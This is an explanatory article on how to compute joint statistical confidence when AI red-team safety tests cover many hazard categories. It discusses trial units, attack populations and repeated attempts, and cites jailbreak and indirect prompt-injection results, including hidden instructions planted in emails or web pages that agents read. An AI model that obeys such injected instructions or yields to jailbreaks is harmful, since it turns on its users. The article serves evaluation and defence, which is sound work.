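# Joint statistical confidence in AI safety tests that cover many hazard categories

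## What a clean safety test shows, and why many categories complicate it

A red-team evaluation is a test in which people or automated tools try to make an AI model produce output that its developer wants it to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon or encouragement to self-harm. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and regulators and customers read the results as evidence about its safety. Most tests cover many categories of harm. A well-defended model often has no failures in any category, even after several hundred prompts in each. The statistical confidence that this result justifies for all the categories together depends on exactly what the evaluator wants to claim.

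### How a test with many categories works

Testers first divide harm into named hazard categories, which they test separately. They write or collect prompts for each category and send them to the model. A grader, either a person or another AI model, checks every response and marks it as a failure if it breaks the rule for that category. The result for each category is a count of failures out of a known number of prompts.

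AILuminate, a public benchmark from the industry association MLCommons, follows this design on a large scale. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve hazard categories. Five concern physical harm: suicide and self-harm, violent crime, sex crimes, child sexual exploitation, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas. Another five cover hate, defamation, privacy breaches, intellectual property infringement, and nonviolent crime. The last two, sexual content and specialized advice on matters such as law or health, are harmful only in some settings. The official test has 1,000 prompts per category. Some prompts imitate a user who asks outright for harmful help, and others imitate a user who knows a little about safeguards and gives a misleading excuse. A group of language models grades the responses, and people check a small share of the grades. A failure counts towards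 the prompt's category, even if the harmful content in the response belongs to another.

This layout is still in use. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) kept the same categories except specialized advice and chose 24 prompts for each of the remaining eleven. They sent the model every prompt in plain form, then one or more times rewritten with jailbreaks, which are known techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. Developers also break down results by category in their own safety reports, such as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

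Suppose that, in a simplified version of such a test, evaluators give a model 300 prompts in each of 12 categories, 3,600 in all, and see no failures. Before testing, they decided that the model would be acceptable only if its failure rate was below 1% in every category. Suppose also that the grader recognises every failure and that the prompts are independent, so that one draw does not affect the next. Three hundred rewordings of a single question would not be independent. Real tests fall short of both assumptions, often badly, but testing many categories creates a difficulty even when both hold.

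### What 300 clean prompts show about one category

A model's failure rate in a category is the probability that a prompt drawn from a stated attack population leads to a failure. The attack population is a set of prompts and their frequencies, and the testers treat their own prompts as a sample from it. The definition must include the population because one model can have very different failure rates against different populations. When Maple and colleagues applied jailbreaks to their prompts without changing the underlying harmful requests, the average share of unsafe responses across eight models rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

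Testers count failures in a sample of prompts, and a count of zero is compatible with many different failure rates. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 has about a 74% chance of getting through 300 independent prompts without a failure. The chance is 22% for a model that fails on one prompt in 200, and 4.9% for one that fails on one in 100. A clean result therefore cannot establish that the failure rate is zero. OpenAI added a similar caution about its alignment tests in a note to its report a few days after publication, saying that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

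High failure rates do become implausible after a clean result, and an upper bound puts a number on how high. An upper bound is a figure computed from the data that is at least as high as the true failure rate in a stated share of repeated tests. That share is the confidence level, usually 95%. For a clean result, the 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would turn up in only 5% of tests. With 300 prompts it comes to 0.99%, just inside the limit of 1%. (The rule of three, a common shortcut, gives almost the same answer: divide 3 by the number of prompts.)

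Medical researchers made this point long before AI testers did. When surgeons were claiming zero deaths, or even zero complications, in their series of endoscopic operations, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that a complication missing from a series can still happen. Loke, Price and Herxheimer (2007), in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, use the same sample size as the example above. If none of 300 participants suffers an adverse effect, they explain, the effect might still be as frequent as 1 in 100. They also advise reviewers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for adverse effects, because finding none in a careless search is weak evidence of safety.

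Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 clean prompts are enough to leave less than a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model that fails 1% of the time. Kaur therefore argues that clean benchmarks deserve more credit than their critics give them, as long as the harm is fairly common. In the example, then, the result in any one category is real evidence, but it only just meets the required standard.

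"95% confidence" describes how often a method is right over many studies, provided that all its assumptions hold. People often misread it as the chance that a particular result is right, but any single bound is either correct or not. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) includes this mistake in a list of 25 common misinterpretations.

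Suppose every model a laboratory tests has a true failure rate of exactly 1% in some category. About one model in twenty will pass 300 prompts without a failure and receive an upper bound of 0.99%, which will be wrong for every one of them. The method is still as reliable as claimed, because the other nineteen models each fail at least once and receive higher, correct bounds. To state the probability that a given model is below the limit, an evaluator also needs a prior distribution, an assumption about how likely the various failure rates were before the test.

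### Twelve bounds at once

In the example, each of the twelve categories has its own 95% upper bound of 0.99%. Kaur recommends reporting a separate bound for each harm category, and each bound is sound on its own. But 95% confidence in each bound doesn't justify 95% confidence that all twelve are correct.

A 95% bound is wrong in at most 5% of repeated tests, so it is right in at least 95% of them. If the twelve bounds are independent, the chance that all of them are right can be as low as 0.95 multiplied by itself twelve times:

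0.95^12 ≈ 0.54, and so 1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 0.46.

At least one of the twelve bounds can be wrong in up to 46% of tests. This maximum rises with the number of categories, from 14% for three to 64% for twenty.

Drug regulators worry about the same multiplication of errors. A clinical trial often measures a drug's effect on several endpoints, such as survival, pain and time in hospital. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance document *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) starts from a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding a benefit on one endpoint. The chance of at least one such mistake rises to about 7% with three independent endpoints and about 22% with ten. It may rise less if the endpoints are correlated. In a safety test, correlation can arise when testers reuse attack templates across categories, so that misleading zeros tend to occur together.

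The 46% is a worst case. A bound of 0.99% is wrong only if the true failure rate is higher than that. The joint error comes near 46% only if the model's failure rate is just above the bound in all twelve categories, so that each category has its own one-in-twenty chance of showing no failures in the test. If one category has a failure rate of 1% and the other eleven never fail, only one bound can be wrong, and the joint error is about 5%.

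The 46% describes the procedure before anyone has seen the data, but the evaluators in the example have already seen clean results in all twelve categories. A model with a 1% failure rate in every category would pass all 3,600 prompts less than once in a quadrillion tests, so the clean run almost rules out a model that is weak everywhere. It is much weaker evidence against a model that has a 1% failure rate in one category and never fails in the other eleven. Such a model would produce a clean run 4.9% of the time, the same as if the evaluators had tested only the weak category.

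### What "95% confident that all are safe" can mean

An evaluator who writes that sentence could mean any of several claims. Each claim has its own kind of error, and a calculation that controls one kind may not control another.

| Claim | What the 95% refers to |
|---|---|
| Each category's bound is reliable when read alone | The bound for one category, chosen before the test, is too low in at most 5% of tests |
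| All twelve bounds are correct together | At least one of the twelve is too low in at most 5% of tests |
| The model passes only if every category passes | A model with even one category at or above the limit passes in at most 5% of tests |
| The average failure rate over the whole test is low | The bound on the average is too low in at most 5% of tests |
| Every category is probably below the limit | The probability, given the data and a prior distribution, that all twelve rates are below 1% |

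Whether the number of categories calls for a correction depends on the claim. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) argues that a joint conclusion needs an adjustment, but separate conclusions about separate hypotheses do not, even when they come from one dataset. It criticizes what it describes as a ritual of adjusting the numbers whenever a study contains many tests. For example, a regulator who relies on the results for all categories together has reason to demand a stricter bound, but the operator of a counselling service who cares only about self-harm has no reason to demand one because the evaluators also tested for defamation.

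The risk of error also depends on the type of joint claim. FDA guidance distinguishes trials that succeed if the drug works on any one of several endpoints from trials that succeed only if it works on all of them. In the first type, every extra endpoint adds a chance of false success, and the analysts must correct for it. In the second, the drug must succeed on every endpoint, so adding endpoints does not raise the risk of approving a useless drug. A rule that accepts a model only if every category passes is of the second type, so the 46% figure does not apply to its verdict. The figure does apply when a developer publishes twelve bounds, whatever they turn out to be, and invites readers to rely on all of them.

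An average gives weaker protection than either. The top AILuminate grade, "Excellent", requires that no more than 0.1% of responses break the rules, which allows 12 failures in 12,000 prompts. All 12 could fall in one category of 1,000 prompts, where the observed failure rate would then be 1.2%. Ghosh and colleagues report a grade for each hazard beside the overall one, so a careful reader would notice the concentration, but someone who saw only the overall grade would miss it.

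### Where the methods come from

Researchers in three older fields have worked on parts of this problem. Clinical trials provide methods for assessing side effects that nobody has yet observed and rules for drawing one conclusion from many endpoints.

Reliability engineers work with equipment that seldom breaks, so they often have to judge a component from a record with no failures. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) estimates that operators need about 300 machine-years without a catastrophic failure to show with 95% confidence that such failures occur at a rate below 1% per machine per year. A trial of ten machines for one year provides only 10 machine-years. As an alternative, the paper suggests breaking the risk down into smaller hazards, validating that breakdown, and adding strong evidence from other sources.

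Rare-event simulation becomes relevant when the failure-rate limit is much lower than 1%. Kaur calculates that the standard that requires 299 clean prompts at 1% requires nearly 30,000 at 0.01%. Twelve categories would then need about 360,000 prompts, all independent and correctly graded. Engineers who study structural collapse or network overload face similar numbers and cannot wait for failures to happen by chance. They steer their simulations towards failure, count the failures, and correct the estimate for the steering.

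## Deciding what counts as a trial, which attacks are sampled and which hazards are listed

The running example uses 300 independent prompts in each of 12 categories and a limit of 1%. To give those numbers a definite meaning, the evaluators first have to decide what counts as one trial, what population of attacks the prompts come from, and which hazards to list. An upper bound of 0.99% applies only to the failure rate that those decisions define.

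### One prompt, one response or one whole attack

For a fixed list of questions, the obvious choice is to count each prompt as one trial. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Testers therefore often sample several responses to each prompt, and can count each response as a trial instead.

Kaur uses a 2023 report by the AI developer Anthropic on its model Claude 2 to show how the two counts get mixed up. In a set of 328 prompts, the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal in four cases. If this means four failures in 328 prompts, the failure rate per prompt is between 0.33% and 3.09%. However, the testers sampled five responses to every prompt, 1,640 in all, and the report does not give the number of harmful ones. Readers therefore cannot work out the failure rate per response,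 which matters most to users because they receive responses.

The choice of trial unit also changes the bound. Suppose the evaluators in the example collect their 300 responses from 60 prompts, five per prompt, and see no failures. If each prompt is a trial that fails when any of its five responses fails, they have 60 trials without a failure and an upper bound of 4.9%. They cannot count the 300 responses as separate trials to get the 0.99% bound, because responses to the same prompt tend to fail together.

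In tests that use long conversations, a trial can be a whole conversation or a single message from the model. In its multi-turn tests, Anthropic counts the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. In simulated conversations about mental health, OpenAI counts the share of the model's messages that follow its policies. If one of the model's twenty messages in a conversation were harmful, the conversation would fail by the first measure and be 95% safe by the second.

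Many red-teamers adapt each attack to the model's previous answers instead of working from a list. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes this way has run one trial, which is the whole attack campaign. Each probe depends on earlier answers, so the probes are neither independent nor drawn from a single distribution. They also all miss the attacks the expert didn't think of. To run a second trial, the evaluators must start again with a different person or random seed and carry over nothing from the first.

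After one clean campaign, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that such a campaign succeeds is 95%, and after ten clean campaigns it is 26%. Even with such a loose bound, a single clean campaign can be strong evidence of safety if campaigns succeed much more often against unsafe models than against safe ones. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, so one clean campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A fixed benchmark needs about 4,400 clean prompts to provide equally strong evidence when distinguishing a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. To use campaigns this way, evaluators have to measure their success rate on a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports such a measurement.

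In a public competition, a trial could be a chat, a submission or a participant. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read while it works, such as an email or a web page. Participants could try an attack in a chat, look at the response, and submit it for judging only if it seemed promising. Their 8,648 successes were 3.2% of the 271,588 chats and 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. Neither figure measures the chance that a given person succeeds, and a small number of skilled participants had an outsized influence on the results.

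The unit can even reverse a ranking. Anthropic tested its model Claude Fable 5.1 against prompt injection in several settings and published both counts in the model's system card (September 2026). These are the results without the company's dedicated defences against such attacks:

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
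| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser use | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |

The attacker broke a larger share of computer-use scenarios (14%) than browser scenarios (9%), partly because it had 200 tries at each computer-use scenario and only ten at each browser scenario. But computer use looks almost forty times safer than browser use when measured by the share of attempts that succeeded.

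Evaluators should also record which system they are testing. Anthropic ran these tests with classifiers that pass some requests to an older model. In the coding test, the older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that the new model, Fable 5.1, answered itself. The 9.26% is a fair figure for the combined system, but we can learn little from it about the new model alone.

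### Which attacks the sample stands for

Once the unit is fixed, the evaluators need to say what the trials are a sample of. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recommend writing this down as a probabilistic threat model, which consists of a rule for which responses count as a successful attack, a distribution over the harmful goals that attackers pursue, and the conditions they work under, such as their resources and their access to the model. An attack success rate then estimates a probability that the threat model defines, just as a survival rate in a clinical trial estimates the survival rate in a population of patients.

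A clean result on one population places no limit on the failure rate in another unless something links the two. Kaur proves this with a counterexample in which a model fails on every prompt of a certain kind and on no others. That kind could be requests in a language that none of the testers speak. The testers almost never draw such prompts, but nearly all real prompts are of that kind, so the test will very probably show no failures and the model will fail almost every time in use.

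A linking assumption lets evaluators extend the bound from their test to real use. Suppose they can defend the claim that no kind of prompt is more than five times as common in real use as in the test. The failure rate in real use is then at most five times the rate in the test, so the bound of 0.99% becomes just under 5%. In Kaur's counterexample, no such multiple exists. Evaluators have to justify the multiple with evidence about real use, which the clean test doesn't provide.

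Kaur also measured how far apart two such populations are, comparing AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful prompts, with 9,089 real user queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On two different measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 against one another but only about 0.055 against the real queries. This shows that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary traffic, as expected, since most people do not ask chatbots for help with crimes. A comparison with real attacks would be more important, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them, so it is unclear how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

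Some developers deliberately choose hard cases. OpenAI built its main safety tests for GPT-6 Astra around conversations that its existing models did not yet handle well, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". A failure rate from such a test probably overstates the rate among ordinary users, and it does not measure what a determined attacker could achieve.

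Attack collections also depend on which models people attacked to build them. OpenAI had attacker models write jailbreaks against its earlier models, and it says this is why those models refuse less often on the resulting test. Anthropic similarly notes that models targeted in the security company Gray Swan's competitions usually do worse on the benchmark built from those competitions, because participants tailored their attacks to them. A new model can therefore look more robust than an old one simply because nobody has had time to write attacks for it. OpenAI tries to reduce a different bias by taking half of the prompts in each of its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker that it did not use in training.

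The attacker's strength matters just as much. Anthropic repeated the coding test with a version of the same automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The 40 scenarios and the tested system stayed the same, but the share of successful attempts rose from 9.26% to 56.87%. Using only the weaker attacker's results, someone could have computed a very tight confidence interval around 9% and still badly underestimated the stronger attacker's success rate, no matter how many trials they ran.

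Even when benchmark prompts closely match real queries within each category, the failure rates don't show how common each category is. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, suggest multiplying a model's failure rate in a category by the share of real queries that fall into it. They apply this to an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, which failed to refuse 4.9% of hateful or toxic prompts and 2.2% of self-harm prompts, a ratio of about two to one. Hateful requests are also more common in real conversations, so the ratio of estimated exposure is about six to one, or roughly 7 in 100,000 queries against 1 in 100,000. The calculation assumes that benchmark prompts in a category are about as likely to cause a failure as real queries in it.

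Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The underlying probabilities must be meaningful to compare, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its probability. One study they examined breaks the second condition. It reported very high attack success in a category called political activities, which had ten prompts. They judged that answering would clearly break the developer's policy for only one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A good deal of the reported success in that category was therefore a model answering acceptable questions.

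### From one attempt to a persistent attacker

The first condition often fails because researchers give one attack more tries than another. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a paper that reported 89% success for its own jailbreaking method and 31% for an older one. The paper allowed the new method 392 responses per prompt and the older one a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 independent responses will be harmful 98% of the time. Extra tries alone could therefore produce a large part of the gap. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful prompts without any jailbreak to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, and sampled 50 responses to each prompt at a setting that makes the output very random. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response counted as a success.

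The general formula is short. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, an attacker who makes k attempts succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

In the running example, the clean result does not rule out a failure rate of 0.99% per prompt. At that rate, an attacker with ten attempts succeeds 9.5% of the time, and one with a hundred attempts succeeds 63% of the time. The evaluators therefore have to specify whether a 1% limit applies to one attempt or to one attacker. To show that an attacker with ten attempts succeeds less than 1% of the time, they need about 2,980 clean prompts per category instead of 299.

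Rounding can make real results appear to depart from the formula. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic reports that attackers succeed against Claude Fable 5.1 with a probability of 0.1% in one attempt, 0.7% in ten and 1.0% in fifteen. Anthropic's more detailed counts show 5 successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, and from that figure the formula gives 0.7% for ten attempts and 1.0% for fifteen, as reported. Using the rounded 0.1% gives 1.0% and 1.5% instead, which wrongly suggests that repeated attempts help attackers less than they would if the attempts were independent.

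Rounding does not fully explain the difference for two other Anthropic models. Claude Opus 5 goes from 0.4% in one attempt to 4.8% in fifteen, where the formula gives 5.8%. Claude Fable 5 goes from 0.6% to 6.5%, where it gives 8.6%. The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose the average success rate per attempt is 1%. If every scenario has that rate, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 9.6% of the time. If one scenario in ten has a rate of 10% and the rest cannot be broken, the figure for a random scenario is only 6.5%, because repeated attempts cannot help on the unbreakable scenarios. As long as the attempts on each scenario are independent, using the average rate in the formula can overstate the risk from repetition but not understate it.

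OpenAI reports a success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra on a nearly identical set of Gray Swan attacks. By the same reasoning, if attempts on each scenario are independent, the average success rate for a single attempt must be at least 0.6%.

An average over scenarios can understate the risk when attackers choose their target. Most of the successes against Fable 5.1 came in tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen, and the figure for fifteen attempts in those tasks was 4.1%, compared with 1.0% overall. Attackers also learn from their failures, which the formula doesn't account for. Adaptive attackers have repeatedly defeated defences whose developers had first reported near-perfect results. Evaluators can allow for this learning by counting a whole attack campaign as one trial. OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak tests come close to this. The attackers adjust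 their strategy during the conversation, and the model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

### Why evaluators fix the categories and limits in advance

A claim about "all categories" depends on how evaluators define the categories. Suppose they find one failure in 300 prompts about fraud and none in 300 prompts about theft. The 95% upper bound for fraud is 1.57%, so the model fails the 1% limit. If they merge the two into a property crime category, they have one failure in 600 prompts and a bound of 0.79%, so the model passes. The model has not changed, but the claim is weaker because it now covers only the average failure rate across fraud and theft.

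Splitting a category has the opposite effect. A category with 300 clean prompts meets the limit, but if a critic later divides it into three parts of 100 prompts, each part has a bound of 3.0% and none passes. The critic may have a good reason to divide it, for example if one part is much more dangerous than the others, but 300 prompts are too few to support a separate claim about each part.

Dropping a category does the most damage. A model with a failure rate of exactly 1% in all twelve categories has only a 4.9% chance of a clean result in any particular category, but a 45% chance of a clean result in at least one. A developer who chooses which categories to publish after seeing the results could therefore show a clean category for this model almost half the time. The published bound would look the same as one for a category chosen in advance. Moving the limit has a similar effect, because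 a limit of 2% no longer tests anything if evaluators settle on it after seeing a bound of 1.57%.

Kaur therefore recommends that laboratories register their harm categories, the failure rates they want to detect, their sampling strategy and their decision criteria before they decide on deployment. In the registered plan for the running example, a trial might be one prompt in a fresh conversation with one sampled response. Evaluators might draw prompts at random from a named collection of attacks, and the model might pass only if the upper bound is below 1% per attempt in each of the twelve categories. The plan should also specify, as AILuminate's rules do, which category a failure counts towards when the prompt and the response belong to different ones.

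Developers sometimes have good reasons to change the list between models. For the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic replaced its older tests on influence operations with sixteen new scenarios and generated ten conversations from each. It also made the grading stricter, so partial help towards a harmful outcome now counts as harmful. OpenAI has retired two sets of prompt-injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them. Both companies announced the changes, and there is no sign that either was hiding a bad result. Still, "no failures in any category" can mean different things in two successive reports, and OpenAI advises against comparing scores across them.

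### Hazards that nobody listed

Registration protects the list of hazards from convenient changes but does not make it complete. A thirteenth kind of harm could be common without affecting the bounds for the twelve listed categories. This weakness is widespread. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks their designers had defined beforehand. Only two look for kinds of risk nobody had foreseen, and 34% specify which risks they leave out.

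The Good–Turing method estimates how much a sample has missed. It estimates the chance that the next trial will show a new type as the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of trials. Alan Turing and Irving Good developed the method at Bletchley Park in the 1940s (*Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics*, 2014), and Good published it in 1953. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) gives a version that counts only the types of interest, which in a safety test would be types of failure.

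The estimate is the number of failure types seen exactly once, divided by the number of independent trials, n. If type i appears in any one trial with probability pᵢ, the chance of seeing it exactly once in n trials is n·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). Summing over all types and dividing by n gives the estimate's expected value, the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). Each term is the chance that a type is absent from n − 1 trials and then appears in the next one. So, on average, the estimate equals the chance of a new type after n − 1 trials, which for large n is practically the same as after n.

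Suppose a weaker model than the one in the example fails on 40 of the 3,600 prompts. The evaluators sort the failures into 14 types, nine of which they have seen only once. The estimated chance that the next prompt produces a new type of failure is 9/3,600, or 0.25%. Since the overall failure rate is about 1.1%, more than a fifth of future failures would be of types the evaluators have not yet seen, so fixing the 14 known types may not be enough.

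The method is almost no use when testing finds no failures. The number of failure types seen once is then zero, so the estimate is also zero, and evaluators cannot take it at face value, just as they cannot with an observed failure rate of zero. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the mean squared error of the estimate can be as high as about 0.61/n. For 300 trials, this means a typical error of 4.5 percentage points in the worst case. The ordinary upper bound is more useful here. Any failure would be a new type, so the bound of 0.99% on all failures in a category also covers new types.

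Software testers can estimate an upper limit on the chance that the next input will reveal a security flaw, even when they have found none so far. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, treats automated software testing like an ecologist's survey, with program behaviours as the species. A fuzzer feeds a program many generated inputs, and the tester records which path through the code each input takes. Even if no input reveals a flaw, many paths will have appeared only once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input takes a new path is above zero. As long as the tester's tools would register a flaw as a new behaviour, the chance of finding a first flaw with the next input cannot be higher than the chance of finding any new behaviour. Böhme tested the approach on six open-source programs, using the equivalent of 8.2 months of fuzzing, and the estimates were reasonably accurate. They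 improved with more inputs even though the fuzzer adapts to what it finds, which breaks the assumption of independent trials.

Evaluators could try the same with a language model by sorting all of its responses, including the safe ones. If six kinds of response each appeared once in 300 trials, the estimated chance of a new kind would be 2%. This is looser than the 0.99% they already have, and it depends heavily on how finely they sort. For a clean run, the estimate is zero if they count all refusals as one kind and close to 100% if they count every differently worded answer as a separate kind. Evaluators have to invent the categories for conversations, whereas a program's code paths are natural categories.

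Perhaps for this reason, Good–Turing estimates seem to be absent so far from published red-teaming of language models. Researchers instead describe the variety of what they found. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts new vulnerabilities per unit of time and how many of six threat categories the attacks reached. *ASPIRE* (2026) uses the Gini–Simpson index, a diversity measure also used in ecology, to check whether a few easy attacks dominate the successes. The index is a poor guide to what remains undiscovered because it gives most weight to the most common types, and rare ones barely affect it.

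Any Good–Turing estimate would also cover only new types of failure that arise among prompts from the same attack population and that the grader would recognise as failures. If red-teamers copy one another's successful attacks, as participants in the Gray Swan competition could, fewer types appear only once and the estimate comes out too low. Running more trials will not reveal a hazard that none of the prompts test. For such hazards, Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers publish a list of the risks they have left out, so that readers do not assume that a test with no failures covered every risk.

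## Bounding the failure rate of one category

Once evaluators have settled what counts as a trial and where the prompts come from, they can bound a category's failure rate using only the number of trials and the number of failures. The calculation is shortest when there are no failures.

### The rule of three

If the true failure rate is p, n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

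(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking the nth root of both sides gives the exact bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The shortcut comes from taking natural logarithms of the first equation, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is approximately 2.996/n, which rounds to 3/n.

| Trials, all clean | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.82% | 6.00% |
| 300 | 0.994% | 1.000% |
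| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.300% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1000% |

The shortcut is always slightly higher than the exact bound, so it is conservative. People usually use it only for samples of more than 30, but even with 20 trials it gives 15%, compared with an exact bound of 14%, as Eypasch and colleagues note. The difference matters only when a result is at the limit. In the running example, the category passes by the exact bound, but the shortcut gives 3/300, or exactly 1%, which would fail a rule that requires a bound below 1%.

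The same formula works at other confidence levels. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, write it as 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error. The 3 in the shortcut becomes 2.3 for 90% confidence and 4.6 for 99%, so 300 prompts with no failures give upper bounds of 0.76% and 1.52%. Their example concerns cisplatin, a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients at a common starting dose. If seven patients take a protective treatment alongside it and all keep their hearing, the 90% upper bound on the rate of hearing damage is 28%. That result is enough to justify a larger trial, but not to recommend the treatment.

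The rule became well known through a 1983 article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review for drug-safety specialists, medical authors were already discussing the rule by 1975, and nobody knows who devised it.

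In their reminder to surgeons, Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations to remove the appendix or gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bound on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. One report had called keyhole surgery "the method of choice" for appendicitis. Eypasch and colleagues considered such statements premature or even irresponsible when they rest on a single series.

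### Bounds after one, two or three failures

The reasoning extends to tests with failures. After k failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would occur in only 5% of tests. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound, after the two who published it in 1934. In symbols, it is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summed over i = 0, 1, …, k,

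where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials fail. With k = 0, only the term (1 − p)^n remains, and the equation is the same as before. With one failure in 300 prompts, the solution is 1.57%. At that rate, a test has a 0.9% chance of no failures and a 4.1% chance of exactly one, which add up to 5%.

There is a shortcut here too. When failures are rare and trials are many, the number of failures approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number, n × p. Evaluators can therefore look up the highest expected number compatible with k failures and divide it by n. Hanley's table of these values, *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable*, gives the multipliers below. (The two-sided columns are for a different kind of interval, explained in the next part.)

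| Failures | One-sided multiplier | Exact one-sided bound for 300 prompts | Two-sided multiplier | Exact two-sided upper limit for 300 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.99% | 3.69 | 1.22% |
| 1 | 4.74 | 1.57% | 5.57 | 1.84% |
| 2 | 6.30 | 2.08% | 7.22 | 2.39% |
| 3 | 7.75 | 2.56% | 8.77 | 2.89% |

For example, two failures in 1,000 prompts give a bound of 6.30/1,000, or 0.63%. For larger failure counts k, the one-sided multiplier is half the 95th percentile of a chi-square distribution with 2(k + 1) degrees of freedom.

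Statistical software computes the exact bound as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses this form of the bound to test guardrails in which one language model screens messages for attacks on another model. Each trial is a malicious message, and a failure is an attack that the guardrail misses.

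A single failure raises the bound by more than half, but the result can still be evidence for a lower failure rate over a higher one. Kaur compares two possible failure rates, 1% and 0.5%, for a model tested on 520 prompts. Under the lower rate, a result with no failures is almost fourteen times as likely, and a result with one failure is still almost seven times as likely. One failure favors the lower rate because a model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times on average.

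### One-sided and two-sided bounds

Many reports give a two-sided 95% interval, which usually allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. An evaluator who only needs to show that a failure rate is not too high can allow the full 5% at the upper end, which lowers the upper limit. Cowan makes this point in *Confidence Limits* (2025), a lecture for physicists.

When a test finds no failures, the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval is zero. The true failure rate can't be below zero, so the 2.5% chance of error allowed for that end is unused. The upper end therefore has 97.5% confidence and is about 3.7/n, compared with 3.0/n for a one-sided 95% bound. The running example meets its 1% limit with the one-sided bound of 0.99%, but not with the two-sided interval, whose upper end is 1.22%. It would need 368 prompts with no failures to pass with the two-sided interval.

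Work on AI safety uses both one-sided and two-sided bounds. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sample many responses to one prompt and bound the probability of a harmful one. They halve the permitted error, as for a two-sided bound, even when they see no harmful response, so at 95% confidence their upper bound after n harmless responses is 3.7/n. Kaur's figure of 299 clean prompts for a 1% limit is one-sided.

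A software default can determine whether a bound is one-sided or two-sided without the user noticing. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) recommend better error bars for language-model tests and provide a few lines of code that use the Python library SciPy. The function they call returns a two-sided interval by default, so anyone who copies the code and uses the upper end as the bound gets 1.22% for 300 prompts with no failures. Setting the function's "alternative" option to "less" gives the one-sided bound.

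Some authors mislabel the one-sided bound as two-sided. Kennedy-Evans and Vargo (2026), in *Early clinical experience with a novel automated fecal management system*, report no harm from a device used on 190 intensive-care patients. They give 3/190, or 1.6%, as the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, but the two-sided figure is 1.9%. For the 47 patients at high risk of bleeding, they give 6.4%, but the two-sided figure is 7.5%.

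Readers can often tell whether a reported upper bound is one-sided or two-sided by multiplying it by the number of trials. If the test found no failures and the confidence level is 95%, a product near 3.0 means the bound is one-sided, and a product near 3.7 means it is two-sided.

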